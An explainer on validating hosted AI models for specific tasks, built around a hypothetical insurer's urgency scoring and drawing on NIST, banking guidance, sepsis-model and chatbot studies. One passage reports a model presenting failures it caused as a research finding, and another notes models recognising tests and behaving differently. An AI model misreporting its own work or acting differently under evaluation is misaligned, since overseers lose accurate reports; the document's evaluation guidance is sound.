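# Validating general-purpose AI models where they are used: task-specific evaluation and drift monitoring

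## What does it mean to validate a model you cannot inspect?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as sorting, summarising or writing text, without separate training for each one. Few of the organisations that use such models build them. One company, the provider, trains the model, runs it on its own computers and sells access over the internet. Another organisation, the deployer, sends in text and gets text back. This is called a hosted model. The deployer sees the inputs and outputs but not the weights, the numbers set during training that determine every output, and it usually learns little about the training data. It also has to trust that the model is the one named. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a study of companies that host other developers' models, treats the model name in the interface as a claim, because the host may be running an older version or a cheaper substitute.

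Validation means gathering evidence that a system is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. With a hosted model, no single party has all the knowledge this requires. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, the developer knows the model in depth but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the requirements and the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. Of the two, only the end user can decide what "good enough" means.

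In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 10,000 complaint letters a month, of which 500 are urgent, such as those from a family without heating in January or a patient who needs approval for an operation next week. The insurer sends every letter to a hosted model, with instructions to return an urgency score. A person reads each letter that scores above a set value, the decision threshold, on the same day. The other letters wait in the ordinary queue. With different instructions, the same model also drafts replies. The two tasks can fail in different ways, because an urgent letter with a low score sits unread, while a bad draft may promise money that the policy does not cover.

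### The model, the system and the words for testing them

The model is only one part of the system the insurer uses to sort letters. The system also includes the software that turns scanned paper into text, the written instructions, the threshold, the queue and the staff who work through it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that AI agents, which call on other software and act on the results, likewise cannot be reduced to their weights, because the documents they retrieve, the tools they use and the logic that connects them all affect the output.

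The insurer has to validate the whole system rather than the model alone. Suppose the scanning software drops the second page of a letter, where the writer mentions the operation. The model may score the remaining text correctly, but the urgent letter still waits. Drawing on experience of validating such applications for financial institutions, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that a failure in any component can produce a wrong or unsafe output even when the underlying model is strong. Conversely, a mediocre model may be good enough if the insurer sets the threshold low and has the staff to read the extra letters.

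People use the terms evaluation, testing, verification and validation loosely. NIST proposes using evaluation as the broad term for determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets defined criteria. Testing is one way of evaluating, in which a strictly specified and repeatable procedure measures some characteristic. Verification is an evaluation that checks a product against its specification, and validation is one that checks it against the requirements of its intended use. NIST takes these last two definitions from the quality-management standard ISO 9000.

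A system can pass verification and still fail validation. If the insurer's specification requires a score for every letter, in a fixed format, within five seconds, a system that does this passes verification. It would still fail validation if it ranked a furious letter about a misspelt surname above a polite one from a widow who cannot pay for a funeral. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements, so a provider cannot validate its model for a use it does not know about, however much testing it does. These definitions are still provisional. NIST again invited comment on what "test", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" should mean when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for organisations to build their own assessments.

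A fifth term, benchmarking, has two senses. In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed scoring method, which makes it possible to compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) treats this as one type of evaluation, and Payzun and colleagues call it an input to validation, "not validation itself". Bankers use the same word for comparing a model's inputs and outputs with those of another model or data source, which is useful to a deployer who cannot inspect the model.

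### Three parts of validation, and what opacity does to them

Banks had to think about validating other companies' models well before language models came into use. The guidance that the OCC (2011), a US bank supervisor, issued with the Federal Reserve lists three core elements of validation: evaluation of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the older text, keeps all three but excludes generative AI from its scope. An insurer can therefore use the guidance as a way to think about validation, but not as a rule.

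Conceptual soundness concerns the quality of a model's design and construction. A reviewer reads the documentation and examines the evidence for the chosen method, variables and data. With a conventional credit model, the reviewer can ask why income is in the formula and whether the loans used to build the model resemble the loans the bank makes.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, uses data from a period that was not used to build the model. For example, if the model gave a group of borrowers a two per cent chance of default, a validator would check whether about two per cent of them defaulted.

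Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. It is meant to confirm that people are using the model properly and that it still performs as intended while products, clients and markets change. Under the 2011 guidance, monitoring includes process verification, which checks that incoming data are accurate and code changes are controlled. The guidance also includes comparison with other models and a review of overrides, the cases where staff overrule the model. A high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision.

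An opaque model limits the review of conceptual soundness more than any other part of validation. The provider withholds the weights and most of the facts about training, so the insurer has no formula to review. A contract can remove this secrecy, but large models are hard to understand even for people with full access. NIST notes that their complexity makes individual outputs hard to explain and that formal verification of the models is not generally achievable.

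A reviewer can still assess whether the deployer's own choices are sound. For Payzun and colleagues, a review of design covers the choice of model, the instructions, the retrieval of documents and the rules for passing a case to a person. The insurer can ask why it wants a score rather than a yes or no, or why the model receives the letter but not the customer's policy, and a reviewer can criticise the answers. The OCC likewise expected banks to document and justify how they customised a vendor's product.

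The loss is still serious because understanding why a model works gives some reason to expect it to work on cases unlike those in the test. A reviewer who understands the credit formula can reason about a new kind of borrower, but the insurer cannot do the same for a new kind of letter. Its evidence covers little beyond the letters it tested and others that closely resemble them.

Outcomes analysis works much better, since it needs only outputs and outcomes. The 2011 guidance already stated that banks "are expected to validate their own use of vendor products". Where a vendor did not give full access to its code, the OCC expected banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking in the banker's sense. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input slightly and checking whether the output changes disproportionately. The insurer can remove the angry adjectives from a letter, leave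 the facts alone and see whether the score changes. For benchmarking, it can send the same letters to another provider's model and study the disagreements. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks. The OCC cautioned against a "false degree of comfort" when a model and its comparator match, and two language models may well miss the same things.

The insurer can still do outcomes analysis, but it needs staff time to establish the outcomes. A bank learns in the ordinary course of business whether a borrower has repaid or defaulted, but somebody has to read a complaint letter to decide whether it was urgent, and a drafted reply may have many acceptable versions.

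Ongoing monitoring also remains partly possible, since the insurer can watch the incoming letters, the scores and the overrides. But the code belongs to somebody else, so the insurer cannot carry out the part of process verification that ensures only approved people alter it and every change is logged. This weakens an assumption behind the whole approach, which *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) identifies as the largely implicit belief that a validated model gives stable outputs between periodic reviews. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year, but a provider may replace a hosted model well within that time.

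Monitoring would be necessary even if the provider changed nothing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, points out that AI models can give different outputs for the same input, and that controlled tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It lists the lack of direct visibility into models as an open gap. It also reports that monitoring depends heavily on the use case. One workshop participant said that common monitoring tools are hard to build because the metrics differ so much, so the insurer probably won't be able to buy its monitoring tools ready-made.

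### Why evidence does not carry over between tasks

Suppose the insurer has tested the model's urgency scoring thoroughly and is happy with it. A manager proposes letting the model draft replies as well, arguing that it has already been validated. But the tests only compared its scores with readers' judgements of urgency. They included no replies, so nobody checked whether a promise in a reply matched the policy. Evidence from validation applies only to the system and task that were tested.

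Whether skill at one task predicts skill at another is an empirical question. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly by running 45 models with published weights on 13 document tasks, including classification, summarising and the extraction of names. Across models, scores on different tasks had an average correlation of +0.66, so a model that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The average fell to +0.09 once the researchers removed the effect of each model's overall quality. This means that if one already knows how good a model is in general, its particular strength at one task barely helps predict its strength at another. Scores on related tasks, however, stayed correlated. The tests used page images in five European languages, so the exact figures may not apply to an insurer's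 letters.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports seemingly contrary evidence. In its analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in scores. This is compatible with the first study, whose +0.66 also reflects a strong general factor. That factor helps in choosing which model to buy, but much less in deciding whether the chosen model is good enough, because correlations describe how models rank and not how well they perform. Models could rank in the same order on two tasks, and the best model could still be excellent at one and unusable at the other.

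Performance on one of the insurer's two tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on the other. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), another factor analysis, found that tasks mostly group by the form of their output. Classification tasks load on some factors and text-generation tasks on others, though two of the eight factors mix both. Scoring urgency is close to classification, while drafting a reply is text generation.

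Even a change of language can create a new pairing. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests how well researchers can forecast scores in a language left out of the data. They could predict the language's average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points, but the error for a particular model in that language was about 6 points. In one of the worst misses, a model scored 23% in English when its size and the features of the language implied 75%. Language features explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to a combination of model and language. Knowing that a language is hard is therefore not enough to predict which model will fail in it. An error of 6 points on the insurer's 500 urgent letters would be 30 letters a month.

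People are inclined to generalise anyway. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this inclination and worked out what it does to performance. An ordinary test measures a model f on a fixed mix of questions:

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here p(x) is the share of question x in the mix, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. The share becomes h(x|f), and performance becomes:

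Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

The change means that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all three kinds. If the questions divide evenly among the three, it gets a third of them wrong. The first model gets none wrong, because the user trusts it only with arithmetic.

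Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by showing online participants a model's answer to one question and asking whether it changed their expectations of how the model would answer another. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 tasks. Larger models matched people's expectations better when little was at stake, but the trend reversed when mistakes had serious consequences, and people became overconfident about the largest models. The participants were not professional software buyers, and the models, which included GPT-4, are now old. Still, the manager's inference from scoring to drafting is the kind that Vafa and colleagues studied.

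The banking guidance is consistent with this. The Federal Reserve considers that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and recommends further analysis of the new use and its limits. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should list separately in its model inventory any variation that warrants its own validation. The insurer's inventory would then have two entries, one for scoring and one for drafting, although a single hosted model serves both. The entries can reasonably share some facts, such as how often the service is unavailable or what the contract says about confidential data, but each needs its own evidence on quality.

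Sharing a model has another drawback. The insurer must collect evidence separately for each task, but a change to the model affects every task at once. The Federal Reserve treats this as aggregate risk, which arises when something could adversely affect several models and their outputs at the same time. Payzun and colleagues note that a newer model may score higher on benchmarks but differ in what it refuses to do, in its sensitivity to the wording of instructions, or in its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. An update that slightly lowered all urgency scores would push some urgent letters below a threshold even though the threshold hadn't changed. The same update might also improve or worsen the drafts. The insurer would have to test both tasks again, probably in the same week and with the same few experienced readers.

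### What can change after validation

NIST observes that evaluation results are generally time-bound, and the insurer's results can go out of date in three ways. The provider can replace the model or alter the software around it. The inputs can change, as when a flood brings thousands of letters about a kind of damage that was rare in the test. The correct answer can also change while the letters stay the same, for instance if a new rule gives the insurer two days to answer a type of complaint that could previously wait a month.

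## Why is a good benchmark score not enough?

A benchmark score measures how well a model does on the benchmark's own cases, with the benchmark's scoring rule and software. The insurer's task may differ in all of these, so even a model that does well on hard examinations needs to be tested on the insurer's own complaint letters before it sorts them. This testing takes staff time, while benchmark scores are free. Providers publish them with each new model, and independent groups rank models on public leaderboards.

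### Where a benchmark and a task differ

The most obvious difference between a benchmark and actual use is in the cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a benchmark of customer messages might consist of short typed complaints about one subject each, while the insurer receives four-page scanned letters in which the urgent fact sits between two paragraphs about the call centre.

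The benchmark may also give a high score to behavior the deployer does not want. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a common measure. Only 500 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly letters are urgent, so a system that marked every letter as not urgent would be 95% accurate but miss every urgent one.

A score also depends on the instructions and software around the model. OpenAI compared how often its GPT-6 Astra and rival models took unwanted actions while operating a computer. To keep the comparison fair, it ran every model with the same generic control software and left out protections that users of its own products normally have. OpenAI reports that Astra does even better with those protections on. A deployer whose instructions are badly worded could get worse results than the test showed.

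A model's training data sometimes contains the test questions or very similar ones, a problem known as contamination. Models scored markedly lower on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers also tend to keep whatever techniques raise their scores on a popular benchmark, so over time their methods come to fit that one test.

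But prior exposure does not explain every good score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, and then its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the model did not depend on familiarity alone.

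Recent models also sometimes show signs of recognising a test, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. This is another reason to test on realistic cases, such as real letters with the scanning errors left in.

Finally, a benchmark usually measures a model's output, while the insurer cares about what people do with that output. Accurate urgency scores help only if somebody acts on the high ones. If the score appears as one more column on a crowded screen, some staff will overlook it.

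### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem when they began to test qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the quality the test is meant to measure. One of its aspects is content validity, which is whether the test covers all the important parts of that quality. The aspect a deployer needs most is predictive validity, which is whether scores predict later performance.

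Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, up to 2024, to 2,189. Screening, first by a language model and then by hand, left 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its makers concluded from the results.

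Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as was often the case for "harmlessness" and similar qualities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% relied entirely on tasks constructed for the test. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell whether a model's lead is real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

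The review assessed what researchers had reported, not how well the scores predict anything, so a benchmark with a poor justification may still predict well. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The sample excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review. More recent evidence is limited but no more reassuring. In October 2026 Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four others.

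### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a prediction model that then scored much lower in an outside test than in its published results. It was not a language model, but much like the insurer, the hospitals had bought a product they could not inspect, and its maker had tested it on other data.

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so its apparent lack of predictive power was not due to a shortage of data.

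Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in good time.

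Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Epic and the researchers had counted different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, but the hospital wanted a warning before then. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under the definitions it used.

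Later tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so at least one hospital saw roughly the performance Epic had advertised. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which a hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the first version in all four systems.

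A vendor's score can therefore be accurate and still not give each hospital the numbers it needs. The alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss far more patients than it expected. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

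Even on one set of patients, the result depends on what the tester counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Muting the model for eight hours after each alert, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts, lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to guessing. The gap can be smaller. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours.

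### Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

The maker of the sepsis model tested it using the wrong definition of success. A model can also give good answers to the right cases and still fail to help the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could be relevant. The researchers then asked participants to imagine themselves in a scenario, choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use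 whatever they normally would at home, and most used an internet search. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

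Much of the information was lost on the way into the model and on the way out. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also had trouble using the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones.

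Two tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing examinations. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and in several cases the score was above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. In the second, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the participants. Their results were only weakly related to the participants' results for choosing a course of action, and unrelated for identifying conditions.

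The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models may well ask better questions and give clearer advice, though Bean, Payne and colleagues thought it uncertain whether better benchmark scores would help real users. The participants were also healthy people reading about invented symptoms, who might have tried harder if they had been ill. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. The lesson about method is less dated, because a test without users cannot measure what they omit or misread. This matters more for the insurer's drafted replies than for its urgency scores, since staff must notice what is wrong with a draft before sending it.

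### What benchmarks do predict

Benchmarks are still useful because, as the previous section described, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies with similar results, in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. An insurer that ignored benchmarks would waste weeks testing models that had little chance of success.

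But even a correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and these studies mostly compared benchmarks with other benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) looked at tasks closer to real use. They tested 23 models on four established common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as those that depend on understanding social situations. The benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only a few of the eight tasks, and revised versions did no better.

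Scores are also less helpful for choosing among the best few models, which is the choice buyers usually need help with. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. Lee noted in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. An organisation that wanted help with programming could have picked the wrong model by relying on the overall score.

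In October 2026, Epoch also tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had roughly the information that a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

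In November Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees either. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer Ethan Mollick (2026) was very impressed by Fable 5.2 but still found it well behind people in parts of many tasks. He writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer take the form of simple errors. They may also be harder for a buyer to spot in a short demonstration.

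Epoch's results come from a handful of tasks at one small research organisation, and they do not suggest that a model would fail at sorting letters. In the October test, the best models were strongest on clearly defined tasks and weakest on those that needed broad judgement, and urgency scoring is fairly well defined. The general index was a reasonable guide to how the models ranked, since GPT-6 Astra was at or near the top of both the index and the test, but the index did not show whether any of the models was good enough.

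The insurer can therefore use benchmarks to choose perhaps three candidates and then test those on its own letters. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, similarly advises in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that leaderboards may serve as a starting point, but that a high position does not guarantee that a model, or a system built on it, is fit for use. Testing on real work can also show that a model is good enough for a task. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

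## How is a test for one task built?

A test for one task starts with the decision that depends on the output, which for the insurer is whether somebody reads a letter the same day. A score that is too low may leave a family without heating for another two weeks. Scoring an ordinary letter too high moves it forward, which does much less harm because staff read every letter eventually. But they can read only so many in a day, so enough false alarms would delay the urgent letters too.

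In other tasks, the ways a system can fail are less obvious. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracing a "critical user journey" by setting out who uses the system, what that person wants and which steps they take. For a member of the public who types in symptoms, the main danger is an answer that leaves out a warning sign. For a doctor who uses AI to draft a discharge summary, the main danger is an invented or missing fact.

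The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two ways to find such dangers. An organisation can work through a published list of AI risks and rate each one, or it can start from what matters most to the people affected. The second way is quicker, but the organisation may have to justify its choices afterwards. The insurer could begin by asking its complaint handlers which past mistakes they remember.

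### Choosing the cases

The insurer can draw on last year's 120,000 letters. A random sample of 600 would contain only about 30 urgent ones, too few to estimate reliably how often the system misses them. The insurer therefore picks 200 urgent letters and 400 others.

At present, the clerks who open the post skim each letter and pull out about 600 a month that look urgent. If the insurer took the 200 only from that pile, the test would leave out every urgent letter the clerks had overlooked, and those are the letters it most needs help with. So it has to search the ordinary queue too. Suppose experienced staff read 1,000 letters picked at random from that queue and find ten urgent ones. Second letters, phone calls and ombudsman cases will lead to more, but mostly from customers who complained again, which the polite widow may not have done.

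The test should include extra urgent letters that do not look urgent. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it rated 52% of all emergencies as less urgent than they were. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. A test made up only of stroke cases would have missed these errors. For the insurer, an equivalent case might be a calm letter that mentions an operation date in its last line.

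The insurer should also add groups of letters that are rare or likely to cause trouble, such as handwritten letters, letters in other languages and letters from a relative on the customer's behalf. As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 cases for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The insurer should report the results for each group separately, because a bad result on 50 handwritten letters would barely show in an overall average.

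A test set with so many urgent letters overstates the share of flagged letters that will be urgent in daily use. Suppose the system flags 180 of the 200 urgent letters and 40 of the 400 others. In the test, 82% of the flagged letters are urgent. In an ordinary month, the same rates would give 450 flags among 500 urgent letters and 950 among the 9,500 others, so only 32% of the flagged letters would be urgent. The insurer has to adjust its results to the real mix of letters before it plans staffing.

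Few organisations have suitable test cases ready. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms for its Global AI Assurance Pilot. The organisations included banks, a hospital and an airport, and each had an application built on a language model. The most common difficulty was finding or producing relevant test data, which 13 of the 17 had trouble with. Ten of the tests used simulated scenarios, nine used cases specific to the application, seven included deliberate attacks and only five used ready-made benchmarks. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, and many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The foundation did not ask for the results, so the pilot does not show how well the systems work.

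Invented letters can fill gaps, for instance where a kind of emergency did not occur last year. Singapore AISI advises starting from real examples and checking the invented ones with experts and against records of actual use. Checking matters because a letter written by a language model may state the urgent fact more clearly than a frightened customer would. Similarly, simulated patients did better than real participants in the medical chatbot experiment.

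### Reference answers

Last year's records show what the clerks did with each letter, which is not always what they should have done. The insurer therefore asks two experienced complaint handlers to decide whether each letter was urgent, without seeing the system's score, the clerk's decision or each other's answers.

The insurer then measures how far the two agree. Simple percentages mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose each reader marks 30 of 600 randomly chosen letters as urgent, but only 10 letters appear on both lists. The readers still agree on 560 of the 600, or 93%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

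κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.933. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the agreement two people would reach if each marked 5% of the letters at random: 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is then only 0.30, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

A low figure usually means the experts understand the task differently. One may count a customer who threatens to go to the newspapers as urgent, while the other counts only risks to health or housing. They should discuss the letters on which they differ, rewrite the definition of "urgent" and try again on new letters. A third person can settle any remaining disagreements. If the experts cannot agree on a definition, the insurer has no standard for judging whether the system is wrong.

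A second reader makes it possible to measure how often people agree with each other, which gives a baseline for judging a model. The UK government's tool Consult lists the themes that occur in responses to a public consultation, then uses a language model to assign themes to each response. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six experts divided the responses among themselves, so only one person checked each response, and they left Consult's themes unchanged in 60% of cases. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers had chosen exactly the same themes only 62% of the time.

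The 60% may also be too high, because the reference answers were not independent of Consult. The experts saw its themes already ticked on the screen and changed them where necessary, so they may have let some stand where they would have chosen others themselves. The median check took 23 seconds, but many responses were short, so a quick check was not necessarily careless.

The same evaluation shows how a loosely defined category can spoil a comparison. The experts used the label "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. Some experts used it when a response raised a new theme that Consult had missed. Others used it for any negative response, or because they had forgotten that a suitable theme existed. The insurer could find such problems early by having its readers label 50 letters before it finalizes the categories.

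The government next tested Consult on a call for evidence about the water industry, comparing it with two groups of experts. According to the UK government's press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, because matching either of two different answers is easier than matching one in particular.

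### Metrics, the human comparator and the pass mark

Two measures correspond to the insurer's two kinds of error. Recall is the share of urgent letters that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged letters that are urgent. Many evaluations combine them into a single figure, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but missed cases and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. The table compares the system described above (A) with a more cautious one (B) over a month with 500 urgent letters.

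| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Urgent letters missed | 50 | 200 |
| Other letters flagged | 950 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 32% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

System B has a much better F1 score but misses four times as many urgent letters. The insurer should judge the systems by recall, provided its staff can handle the number of letters flagged. Singapore AISI notes that precision may matter more in other tasks, such as content moderation, where a false alarm can remove legitimate speech.

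Sometimes neither measure reflects what matters for the decision. Officials who read a consultation summary mainly want to know which themes came up most, so Makinson and colleagues also compared how Consult and the experts ranked the themes. On each of the six questions, themes moved by about one place or less on average, and at most one theme moved by more than two. In the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes changed places. Consult counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, while the experts counted 250 and 329. Makinson and colleagues called the effect on the rankings negligible, but whether a swap like this is negligible depends on what somebody would do differently if the other theme came first.

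A score means little until the insurer knows how well the present process works. The search of the ordinary queue gives a first estimate. If 1% of the 9,400 letters left there each month are urgent, the clerks miss about 94 of the 500 urgent letters and catch roughly 80%. This estimate rests on only ten letters, so a larger search would be worthwhile. The model should be compared with clerks working at their normal speed, because two experts with plenty of time will do better than anyone does during a normal working day.

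The fairest comparison for Consult uses F1 scores. In the water exercise, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. By this measure, Consult agreed with the experts at least as well as the two groups agreed with each other. It sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

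The insurer should set its pass mark before anybody sees the results. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the project will find reasons to accept a disappointing score. IMDA includes setting the pass mark in the first step of testing, along with choosing the risks, and holds that no single standard can suit every application. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinicians and developers to set the mark together, according to the clinical risk. Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with people or with an earlier version, and separately listing the failures that are unacceptable however good the average score.

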